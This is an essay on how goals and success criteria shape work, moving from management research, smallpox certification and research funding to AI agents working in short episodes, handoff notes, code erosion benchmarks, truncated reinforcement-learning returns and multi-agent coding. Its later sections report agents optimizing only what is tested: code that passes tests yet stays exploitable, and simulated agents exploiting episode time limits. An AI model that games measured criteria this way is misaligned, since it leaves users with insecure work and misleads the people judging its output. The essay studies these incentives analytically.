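In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues accepted that specific goals raise performance, but argued that managers set them too freely and that researchers had neglected the harm. They compared goals to a prescription drug with serious side effects. In the early 1990s, for example, the retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs.

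They also cited an experiment in which students proofread a paragraph containing grammar and content errors. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those told to correct only one. In another experiment, which Ordóñez and Schweitzer ran with Bambi Douma, people with a specific, difficult goal were more likely to overstate their results, especially if they had narrowly missed the goal. Specific goals can also interfere with learning. In an air traffic control simulation, a performance goal hindered people who were still learning the job.

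Some of their other examples are weaker. They argued that taxis are scarce in New York on rainy days because drivers earn faster in the rain, reach their daily earnings target sooner and go home early. The target would then be a bad stopping rule. But Henry Farber's *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015) later examined every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more.

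The paper also blames the Ford Pinto's dangerous fuel tank on the goal of a car "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000", and adds that Ford calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a repair. Gary Schwartz had shown in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the document usually cited for this calculation was actually one Ford had written for a federal regulator about fuel leaks when cars of any make roll over.

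*Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (Locke and Latham, 2009) objected that the case against goals rested largely on anecdotes. Locke and Latham accepted the experiment on overstated results but asked whether it was typical, and noted that they had been among the first to warn of the dangers. The rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), agreed that the finding wasn't typical. Ordóñez and her colleagues said this was their point, because most goal-setting experiments give people no chance to cheat, take unhealthy risks or neglect something that nobody measures.

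Another anecdote concerns General Motors, which in 2002 had 28.2% of the US market for cars and light trucks and set a goal of 29%. Its executives wore pins with the number 29, and the company lost money on cars it sold with interest-free loans.

The critics seem right that the experiments can't show how often goals do harm in settings where harm is possible. Their anecdotes can't show this either, because nobody collects stories about companies where a target caused no trouble. The benefit of specific goals is therefore best established for work like loading trucks, where the measure covers nearly everything the employer wants.

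The dispute also bears on who should set the goals. People are more committed to goals they helped to choose, a central idea of management by objectives, but Ordóñez and colleagues warn that people may choose easy ones.

### Vague goals in government

Government agencies often have missions that nobody can measure easily. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, developed four measures of how vague an agency's goals are:

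- how hard its mission statement is to understand
- how much room it has to interpret the laws it carries out (directive ambiguity)
- how far it judges its performance by subjective indicators or amounts of work, instead of objective results (evaluative ambiguity)
- how many goals it has without a clear order of importance (priority ambiguity)

In a second paper, *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (2005), Chun and Rainey compared these measures with a survey in which federal employees rated managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work. After controlling for other agency characteristics, they found that agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity had lower ratings on all four. Agencies with more priority ambiguity had lower ratings for managerial effectiveness.

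This is a correlation, and the direction of cause isn't clear. An agency that tries to prevent wars has vaguer goals and less visible success than one that prints passports and can count them. The ratings also came from the agencies' own staff, who may feel more productive when they have a number to reach. Vagueness can also be useful. *A Conceptual Framework for Analysis of Goal Ambiguity in Public Organizations* (Rainey and Jung, 2015) reviews good effects of goal ambiguity as well as bad ones. For example, legislators who disagree about what an agency is for may be able to agree only on a vague law.

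### How the world confirmed the end of smallpox

A few missions do reach an end, such as the intensified campaign against smallpox that the World Health Organization (WHO) launched in 1967. A 1962 definition of eradication was based on vaccination programmes, so it measured a country's effort. From 1968, WHO instead required that the disease stop spreading from person to person. This criterion was better because a country could vaccinate most of its people and still have outbreaks among the rest.

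To count as free of smallpox, a country had to go at least two years without a case, and its surveillance had to be good enough to have detected one. Smallpox suited this test because nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, many survivors had lasting facial scars, and the virus had no animal host.

Each patient typically passed the disease on within two or three weeks, so an outbreak could stay hidden for two years only through a chain of at least 35 or so unreported cases. If surveillance missed four cases in five, and each miss was independent of the others, the chance of missing 35 in a row would be

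0.8³⁵ ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,500. In a war zone the misses wouldn't be independent, because perhaps nobody there is reporting anything. The Horn of Africa, where warfare had hindered the programme, was one of the last regions that WHO could certify.

Health workers searched for unreported cases of smallpox, kept registers of rumours and took samples from people with a fever and a rash. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* describes a well-publicized reward for anyone who reported a confirmed case. Independent experts then examined each high-risk country's records and visited areas they chose themselves. According to *Smallpox*, a history of the disease and its eradication, international commissions visited 79 countries with two thirds of the world's population between 1977 and 1980. The other 121 countries submitted statements.

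In India, surveyors also checked 271,897 preschool children for facial scars in national surveys and found none. Even if these children were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per 100,000, or roughly 1,100 scarred children among the country's approximately 100 million preschoolers. The surveys therefore couldn't replace the searches and rewards.

The national surveys found scars on 38 of 224,297 schoolchildren, while the international commission found them on 18 of 26,665, about four times the rate. The commission may have looked more carefully or gone to places where the disease had been worse. Either way, it had good reason not to rely on the national figures alone.

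The commissions still depended partly on evidence that governments prepared for them. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence* examines the file on Bhutan, which was vague about past outbreaks and emphasized the country's rumour registers. The file was meant to persuade the commission that uneven data were no cause for concern.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. A global commission concluded in December 1979 that the disease was gone, and the World Health Assembly accepted this in May 1980. Other diseases can require a wait of more than two years. For Guinea worm, a parasite that can take about a year to emerge from the body, WHO requires at least three years without a case in people or animals, according to *Progress Toward Global Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease) Eradication, January 2023–June 2024*.

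Most smallpox vaccination ended after WHO achieved its goal of stopping transmission, but eradication created new work. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) describes a five-year programme that included surveillance of monkeypox, a related disease, and supervision of the remaining stocks of smallpox virus. Keeping the virus contained is a task with no end. Two laboratories, in Russia and the United States, still hold it, and safety experts inspect them every two years.

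### The March of Dimes after polio

In 1938, Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, better known by the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. The foundation paid for the care of polio patients and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. In 1958, it took up birth defects as a new cause. The United States still had several thousand cases of polio that year, but the vaccine had made the disease preventable.

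The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers for *The Volunteers* (1957), which was published before the foundation announced its new cause. He thought the foundation would probably find one, because it had a national network of local chapters and many volunteers valued it for more than its work on polio. Sills called such a change a succession of goals.

Under UMass Boston's definition, a project to defeat polio would have finished by releasing its people and money. The foundation had no termination condition requiring it to do this once it met its goal, so its leaders could decide what came next. Continuing was arguably a good use of a network that had taken twenty years to build, and birth defects were a serious problem. But an organization that chooses its own next goal has an interest in finding one, and a donor who had given money to defeat polio might have preferred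 to decide again where it should go.

### Funding researchers instead of projects

Research funders can require a project plan with stated aims, or choose a scientist and leave the aims open. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the two approaches in the life sciences. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appoints researchers for five years at a time. It allows them to change direction, is fairly lenient at the first review, and reduces funding gradually if it doesn't renew an appointment. A standard NIH grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for experiments the applicant described in advance. An early failure makes renewal much harder.

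The researchers followed 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed and 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on grants like those from NIH. They compared how each group's output changed over time, giving more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. Changes in the subject keywords on the HHMI scientists' papers suggested that these scientists were exploring new topics.

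HHMI scientists also published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than even their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. But total output rose by 39%, so the share of flops hardly changed. The share of papers in the top 1% rose by about 40%, which is stronger evidence that their work had changed.

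The comparison can't show which feature of the programme made the difference. HHMI also provides more money and prestige, and it didn't choose its scientists at random. Its selectors may have recognized promise that earlier publications didn't reveal. Citations are an imperfect measure too, because some papers aren't recognized until decades later.

Each HHMI appointment and its funding expire unless reviewers renew the appointment. HHMI doesn't set a detailed success criterion in advance. The reviewers look back at five years of work, including work that nobody had planned, and judge whether it was worth supporting.

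### What organizations need besides written goals

A written goal can become the wrong goal without anyone noticing, so someone has to review it. HHMI's reviewers do this for individual scientists. *National, Regional and Global Certification Bodies for Polio Eradication* (Datta, Tangermann and colleagues, 2017) describes independent bodies at three levels that meet regularly to examine data on immunity, surveillance and laboratory tests. Such a board is most useful if its members don't do the work they judge, can inspect evidence that nobody selected for them, and have the power to change the goal or end it. The library's board could ask in July whether the 540 children are reading the books, and drop the loan target if they aren't.

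Reviewers also need to know why people chose the goal and what they have already tried. WHO set out to document the whole smallpox campaign, partly to allay fears that the disease might return. A doctor who sees a suspicious rash years later needs a laboratory that can test it and a record of how earlier teams contained outbreaks. The library needs to record that its target of 600 assumed the book van would visit all five schools. Otherwise, if a broken van causes a shortfall, next year's staff may think the children weren't interested.

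Staff who stay know things that nobody thought to write down, such as which head teacher answers letters and which prefers a visit. They also notice problems that fall between two projects, since they will still be there when those problems become urgent. When the March of Dimes changed its cause to birth defects, it kept experienced volunteers that a new charity would have lacked. But staff who stay may also defend a goal to protect their own jobs and habits. Fixed terms for board members can offset this without dispersing the staff.

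## What is lost when continuing work is cut into episodes?

An AI service that ends after each task, and remembers nothing of it, resembles a library that replaces its whole staff after every project. The new staff know about the head teachers and the book van only what the old staff left behind. Cutting continuing work into such episodes can lose three things over time:

- knowledge that the next episode doesn't receive
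- freedom in later work, because early choices constrain it
- benefits that arrive after the episode ends, so that the episode gets no credit for them

### Taking over someone else's work

In late 2018 the research organization Ought tested how well people could program if nobody worked on a problem for more than ten minutes. Each player worked on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving math problems by relay*). In all, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

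The relay averaged 72 minutes per problem, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The relay was therefore probably less efficient, but Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison. The players were new to the format, and 15 of the problems had chains of five players or fewer. The longest chain, with 41 players, failed, probably in part because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes.

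One player said that some problems came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and that reading the notes could take the whole turn. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Hospitals face the same difficulty at every change of shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied a remedy called I-PASS in children's units at nine hospitals. The departing doctor should cover illness severity, patient summary, action list and situation awareness, which includes plans for what might go wrong. The final S stands for synthesis by the receiver, in which the arriving doctor repeats the main points back.

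Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions after the hospitals adopted I-PASS. Preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, or about one fewer case for every 70 admissions. The handoff conversation took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study compared each hospital with itself at the same time of year, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. But unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which suggests that patients hadn't simply become easier to treat. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included workshops, observation and a publicity campaign, so the improvement can't be credited to the checklist alone. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that surgical teams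 still wrote better handoffs 18 months after training, but readmissions did not change significantly.

### Do notes or a lasting memory help AI agents?

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent partway through software repairs and had a new agent take over. The new agent always received the original task and the code as the old agent had left it. The table shows the effect of giving it more information when both agents used the same model, Qwen3.6-27B.

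| Received besides the code | Median number of logged events | Repairs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 46.4% |
| Full record of the old agent's work | 41 | 52.5% |
| Free-form notes | 53 | 51.4% |
| Notes with fixed headings | 55 | 50.8% |

Two other models also needed fewer events with notes, and fewer still with the full record. The effect on success was less certain, because for two of the three models the gain from notes was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the code already passed the tests and the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 ordinary unfinished cases, the models completed 14 to 24% of repairs without any notes or record, and 24 to 28% with whichever kind helped most. So the notes mainly saved the new agent from rediscovering what the old one knew.

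In these repairs, the problem was in the task description from the start. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, 2026) studies knowledge that agents have to work out for themselves, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. An agent plays one "life" in a world, scores from 0 to 5, and then faces the same rules in a different starting situation. In one setup, a single agent played eight lives and remembered them all. Liu compared this with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters.

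Notes of that length could hold all the rules, and every model averaged at least 4.6 when given a note written by the world's designer. But all six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent with full memory. By its eighth life, the chain had only matched the score that the single agent reached after 2.5 to 4.1 lives. In the later lives, GPT-6 Astra reached the goal 65% of the time in the chain and 82% with its full memory.

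Two further versions of the chain showed where the loss came from. These are the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol in the ten worlds where it lost most:

| What the next player receives | What the note is based on | Average score in lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The records of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| The records of all earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
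| Its own memory, since the same agent plays on | No note | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm as long as the new one could read the full records. Most of the loss, 1.82 of 2.59 points, came from writing each note from the note before it. Some rules take several lives to recognize. An agent that sees one odd event doesn't know that it matters and leaves it out of the note, so a later agent that sees a similar event can't compare the two.

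A more structured format did not fix this. When Liu asked for a ledger of what the agents had confirmed, ruled out or left open, the score was 1.57, slightly below the score for ordinary notes. A decision log that people only add to might do better, because old entries stay unchanged, but it would still omit anything nobody thought worth recording.

The lesson is to keep the original records outside the agent and write each new summary from them. But eight lives in a toy world make a short record, and three years of running a shop would produce far more than an agent can read at once. AI agents that run simulated shops already sometimes forget what they learned earlier. An agent can search a long record, but only for things it knows to look for.

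### Early choices that later work inherits

Even a new agent with a perfect record of earlier decisions has to work within them. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses how to build it.

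One problem asks for a code search tool that at first has to search only Python files. Later it must also handle JavaScript and C++, find patterns in the structure of code, make corrections, and finally support three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the program may have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

An agent solves a checkpoint if the program passes all the hidden tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. None of the 15 models solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of checkpoints. It met all the new requirements at 28.1% of checkpoints, so in nearly half of those cases the program failed only on something an earlier checkpoint had required. Maintainers who review a single patch, as in METR's study, can't see how such failures build up.

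Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code in two ways. Erosion is the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overcomplicated functions, the named blocks of code that each do some job. To calculate it, they first give every function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC is the number of lines of code in the function. CC is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it, which grows as programmers add conditions and loops. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

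Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a CC of 20, which gives it a mass of 200. It also has ten smaller functions, each with 25 lines, a CC of 4 and a mass of 20, which add another 200. Erosion is then 0.5. If the agent puts the next feature into the big function, bringing it to 144 lines and a CC of 30, erosion rises to 0.64.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240. It had written two nearly identical blocks of code for each of seven settings, when one shared function would have been enough. *agent copy pasta*, a post about an earlier version of the benchmark, likewise describes agents that extend programs when they should also restructure them.

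The researchers compared the agents' code with 473 Python projects written by people:

| | AI agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

The difference in average quality is large, but the difference in how fast quality declined is harder to interpret, because every checkpoint adds a feature, while a change to a human project may only correct something small or tidy the code. Erosion is also a poor predictor of failure. Its correlation was −0.018 with the share of tests passed at the next checkpoint and 0.167 with the cost of that checkpoint. The code became harder for people to read, but these figures are weak evidence that its structure caused the later failures.

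Better instructions improved the code from the start. When a prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it also solved fewer checkpoints, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. A prompt that asked for a plan first had a similar but smaller effect on quality. With either prompt, quality generally kept declining at about the same rate as without it. GPT-5.4 was an exception, as its code improved from start to finish when it had the list of bad habits.

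Newer models have made modest progress. GPT-6 Astra led the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, in November 2026, solving 16.3% of checkpoints. Its verbosity of 0.16 was below the human average, but its erosion was 0.56. The leaderboard gives averages over whole runs, so it can't show whether newer models' code degrades more slowly. It does not yet list Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

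### Benefits that arrive after the end

Even an agent that could keep a program tidy may have no reason to do so if only later episodes benefit. Reinforcement learning gives a precise description of the problem. If an episode ends at time T, and γ is the discount factor, the return cut off at T is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(T−1) × R_T

Nothing after T counts. The alternative is to add the discounted value of the state in which the episode ends:

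G + γ^T × v(S_T)

Here S_T is the final state, and v(S_T) is the discounted reward that someone could expect to collect by carrying on from there.

Suppose a service runs a shop's server for four weeks at a time and discounts rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 per week. A normal week has a reward of 10. In week 4 the service can replace a worn disk, which lowers that week's reward to 7. If it doesn't, the disk will fail in week 5, and that week's reward will be only 2. From week 6 on, the reward is 10 a week either way.

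| | Replace the disk | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Return cut off after week 4 | 32.2 | 34.4 |
| Value of the final state | 100 | 92 |
| Return with the discounted final value added | 97.8 | 94.8 |

Judged on four weeks, the service should leave the disk alone. Judged on the final state as well, it should replace it. In general, if maintenance in the last week costs c and saves b in the week after, it is worthwhile when

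γb > c

In the example, this is 7.2 > 3. The cut-off return omits b, so the service would skip the maintenance however large b was.

Longer episodes reduce the problem but don't remove it. If maintaining a service takes four weeks to show a benefit, there is never a reason to do it in a four-week episode, and even in a year-long episode there is no reason to do it in the last four weeks.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of behaviour in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In one puzzle, an agent earns 1 for jumping into a trap and then loses 1 at every step it spends there. An agent that knows the time limit and maximizes the cut-off return will wait until the last step and then jump. If the losses after the cut-off also count and γ is 0.9, they add −9 to the return, so the agent should never jump.

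They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forwards. When it could see how much time was left in its 300-step episodes, it learned to dive at the end, gaining some distance but falling over. When the training method added the value of the final state, a robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. This shows that an agent trained in short episodes can learn behaviour that suits work without an end. But this is early work on simple puzzles and simulated robots, so it doesn't show how often today's language-model agents neglect the next episode.

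The method depends on a good estimate of v. The robot could learn one from a huge number of attempts, but the shop would have to work out in advance what a server with a worn disk is worth. That estimate stands in for everything that happens later, and it can mislead as other surrogate measures do.

Adding the final value also weakens Drexler's safety argument for bounded tasks, because the service again gains from what happens after its task ends. A narrower reward avoids most of this problem. The owner can have someone inspect the disk at the end of week 4 and give the service credit if the disk is sound. The service then has a reason to replace the disk but gains nothing from what happens afterwards. But it may neglect anything the inspector doesn't check.

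The owner can also make repair a separate task. A team might spend every fifth episode restructuring its program, and finish when all the old tests still pass and no function has a CC above 10. Orlanski and colleagues asked the agent for tidy code while it was adding features, so their results don't show how well separate repair episodes would work. In Ought's relay, some players spent their turns cleaning up notes and writing down next steps. A repair task needs a careful criterion, because an agent could meet the CC limit by splitting a long function into pieces that make no sense separately.

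### What episodes gain

A new agent can review earlier work without having committed to it. In the ten worlds where GPT-6 Astra's chain lost most, new agents with the full record scored 0.49 points higher than the agent that had played every life. The other two models tested this way showed no clear difference. Sometimes starting over is better than inheriting the work. In a web-search experiment in *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a stronger model took over a weaker one's unfinished search and its full record. The stronger model came close to the quality it achieved alone, but cost more than if it had discarded the search and started again.

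Hospital handoffs may bring a similar benefit. Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions under I-PASS, perhaps partly because having to repeat the case back makes an arriving doctor more likely to notice that something doesn't fit. But a fresh reviewer needs enough time. In Ought's longest relay, 41 people had ten minutes each, and all of them missed the bug.

Episodes can also keep errors from spreading. Suppose that the service picks up a false belief in one episode in twenty, for example from a fraudulent email. If it forgets everything at the end of each episode, the belief affects only that episode. If every episode adds to a shared memory that nobody checks, the memory has a 64% chance of containing at least one such belief after twenty episodes, and all later episodes may rely on it. Notes can pass on errors too. When a note in Liu's chains stated a rule wrongly, the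 next note repeated the mistake about half the time or more, and corrected it in only 16 to 20% of cases. An owner who wants to preserve knowledge without preserving errors therefore has to check what goes into the memory, and keep the original records so that someone can trace a false belief to its source.

The end of an episode is also a convenient time to intervene, because the owner can change the instructions, switch to another model or restore last week's copy of the code without interrupting a half-finished job. The owner can also choose not to start the next episode. But if a scheduler starts it automatically a second later, nobody has time to do any of this, so the owner has to decide in advance which episodes need a person's approval.

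## What is missed when each task is judged on its own?

Services that run at the same time may compete for the same money or change the same product. An owner who checks each task only against its own success criterion won't see how one task affects another.

### When parts can be handled separately

Judging parts separately can save a lot of work. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a hypothetical safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who can test only whole combinations will need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The click works like a success criterion for one dial, and it helps only because the correct setting of each dial doesn't depend on the others.

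Few systems separate so completely, but many are what Simon called nearly decomposable. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. The walls between its rooms let a little heat through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after several hours the cubicles within each room will be about equally warm, but the rooms will still differ. After several days the whole building will be at almost the same temperature.

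Heat flows between cubicles i and j at a rate rᵢⱼ for each degree of temperature difference. The building is nearly decomposable if rᵢⱼ is large between neighbouring cubicles in the same room and never exceeds a small number ε between cubicles in different rooms. In the short run, each room's temperature then changes almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the other rooms only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

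When an owner divides up work, separate checks on each task may be accurate for a week but misleading over a year, because small effects between tasks add up. A single strong link can also make tasks too interdependent to judge separately. Simon noted that most industries trade mainly with a few others, but that consumers are strongly linked to nearly all of them. Similarly, ten services within a shop might each find that a weekly email to every customer raises sales, but customers who get all ten might stop reading any of them.

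### Sharing a budget between two tasks

Suppose two tasks share 100 units of effort. Spending x units on the first produces a value of 8√x, and spending y units on the second produces 6√y. The budget is the only link between them. At the best split, one more unit must be worth the same in either task, because otherwise moving a unit would raise the total. The condition is

4/√x = 3/√y, with x + y = 100

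which gives x = 64 and y = 36.

| Effort on the two tasks | Value of the first | Value of the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 36 | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| 50 and 50 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 99 |
| 100 and 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

An equal split loses only 1%, so a rough division would do here. But if the first task is judged only by its own value and effort isn't counted against it, it will get all 100 units.

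Charging each task a price per unit prevents this. At a price of 0.5, the best request for the first task is 64 units, which maximizes 8√x − 0.5x, and the best for the second is 36, which maximizes 6√y − 0.5y. Each request can be calculated without information about the other task, and the planner doesn't need to know either formula. The requests would total about 156 units at a price of 0.4 and about 69 at 0.6, so the planner can adjust the price until they add up to 100.

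Prices work less well when tasks affect each other in ways nobody knows about. Suppose each unit of effort on the first task also does 0.5 of damage to the second task's results, and neither task's score includes the damage. At a price of 0.5, the split is still 64 and 36, but the total falls to 68. The best split, about 23 and 77, gives a total of almost 80. The planner could reach it by setting the price of effort at about 0.84 per unit for the first task and about 0.34 for the second, but would have to discover the damage first.

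Prices can also lag behind a sudden change. Suppose the second task is security and an attack triples its value overnight, to 18√y. Its demand at the old price will be 324 units, more than three times the whole budget. A price of about 0.98 would bring total demand back in line with the budget, but until the planner finds that price, someone has to decide which task goes without.

Judging each task on its own also requires estimating what the work is worth. A team that speeds up a checkout can estimate the extra sales, but a security team can hardly estimate the value of another week of its work when serious breaches are rare, so it has no sound basis for deciding how much effort to put in.

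### Why a bonus can be worse than no bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job and not another. In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care the contractor takes over details. The model assumes that:

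- an hour spent on details costs the contractor as much effort as an hour spent on the schedule
- the contractor willingly works a certain number of hours without a bonus, and doesn't mind how to divide them
- the job is worthless to the homeowner if the details get no attention at all
- the contractor's pay is a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured punctuality

If α is above zero, an hour on the schedule earns a bonus and an equally tiring hour on details earns nothing. The contractor therefore spends every hour on the schedule, and the job is worthless. If α is below zero, the contractor ignores the schedule. If α is zero, the contractor still works the hours and divides them as the homeowner asks. So a fixed payment is best, even though punctuality can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward finishing on time, while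 contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor the quality of the work.

The result is this stark because one kind of effort replaces the other hour for hour. More generally, if the measurement is exact and the worker still does some of both kinds of work, the best bonus is

α = V₁ − d × V₂

V₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, V₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If V₁ is 10, V₂ is 12 and d is one half, the bonus should be 4 instead of 10. If V₂ is 24, the formula gives −2, and the employer would do better to pay no bonus. When more measured work also leads to more unmeasured work, d is negative and the bonus should be more than V₁.

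### An experiment in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) studied 126 workers at five firms in Fujian province between 2009 and 2012. The workers worked alone on simple jobs, such as packing clocks and alarm devices. Managers recorded how much each person produced, but inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't trace defects to individuals. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check every product and note who had made it.

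After a first round under normal conditions, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the groups swapped. The bonuses came to about 40% of base pay, and the workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

| Effect of the bonus, compared with the encouraging letter | Output per hour | Defect rate |
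|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Workers on a fixed hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Workers already paid by the piece | +3.7% | No significant change |

The large percentage changes in defects are relative to a low base. On average, workers made 1.2% of possible mistakes after the encouraging letter and 1.6% under the bonus. The 72.4% is an estimate from comparing each worker's defects across rounds on a logarithmic scale, and about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects.

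Output still rose after subtracting the defects. If each product could have at most one mistake, these figures would mean roughly 25 extra products for every extra defect. That is a good trade if the defect is a crooked label, but a terrible one if it exposes every customer's address.

The difference between the two pay systems is less certain, because the researchers didn't assign workers to them at random. Hong and colleagues suggest that people already paid by the piece were working near their limits, so a bonus could change little. Whether managers can see quality also seems to matter. Hossain and List (2012) had paid a similar bonus in one of the same factories, for tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality.

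### Features and security in one product

An AI service doesn't get tired, but its time and tokens are limited, and its training or acceptance test can act like the contractor's bonus. If one service has to add features and keep the product secure, but only the features are tested, it has an incentive to use all its time and tokens on features.

Giving a model tests to work from can make its program less secure. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model MiniMax-2.5 wrote a program that handles web requests. When it had tests, its program passed all the functional ones, but 42% of attacks on the program succeeded, compared with 25% when it had no tests. Another model, Kimi-2.6, wrote three programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. All three passed every public test, yet 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded, because no test checked whether a program refused overlapping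 fragments. These are small samples. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 cases in which an agent's code passed its basic checks but did not meet the security goal. In 52 of them, the agent's repair had introduced a new vulnerability.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports putting easily measured tasks into one job with strong rewards, and the other tasks into a second job with weaker rewards. A shop could do this with a feature service that must pass tests and a security service that has its own budget. The feature service then can't spend the security budget, but it can still undo the security work because both services change the same software.

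Suppose the feature service lets customers open an order from a link in an email, without a password. Its work passes if the link shows the right order. That week, the security service confirms that nobody can reach any existing order page without logging in. Its work passes too, because it tested the product before the link was added. Once the shop combines their work, anyone who is forwarded the email can read the customer's address. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents write less secure code when related code in the same program is insecure, so the next service may copy the passwordless link.

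### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

To study such failures, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues built 155 pairs of programming tasks (*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, 2026). Each pair represents two developers who separately ask for changes to the same software. In 85 pairs the changes clash. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and the other wants it in descending order, so two agents rewrite the same line in different ways. In the other 70 pairs the new pieces of code have to fit together. They won't if, for example, one agent's function returns a list while the other agent's code expects a dictionary. Every pair has a solution that satisfies both requests.

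The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, on 85 of the pairs.

| Arrangement | Clashing changes | Changes that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| One agent gives each task to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents work in turn | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents work at once and can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
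| The same, and each also has the other's request | 56% | 83% |

Six other combinations of model and software showed the same pattern. On average, their success on clashing changes fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two agents that had no information about each other.

In 58% of the failures involving clashing changes between agents working at the same time, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed both sets. Nearly all of these caused a merge conflict, which standard tools report, so a developer would notice. Failures where the agents' code didn't fit together are harder to spot. In 53% of them, the code merged without warning but didn't work because the agents had chosen different names or data formats.

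Better tests of the separate parts helped only a little. When each agent could debug against the tests for its own task, joint success on clashing changes reached 38%, compared with 98% for a single agent with both sets of tests. Messages helped less than one might expect, partly because agents read them too late. Agents left about a third of their messages unread, and read only 21 to 23% before first changing the code.

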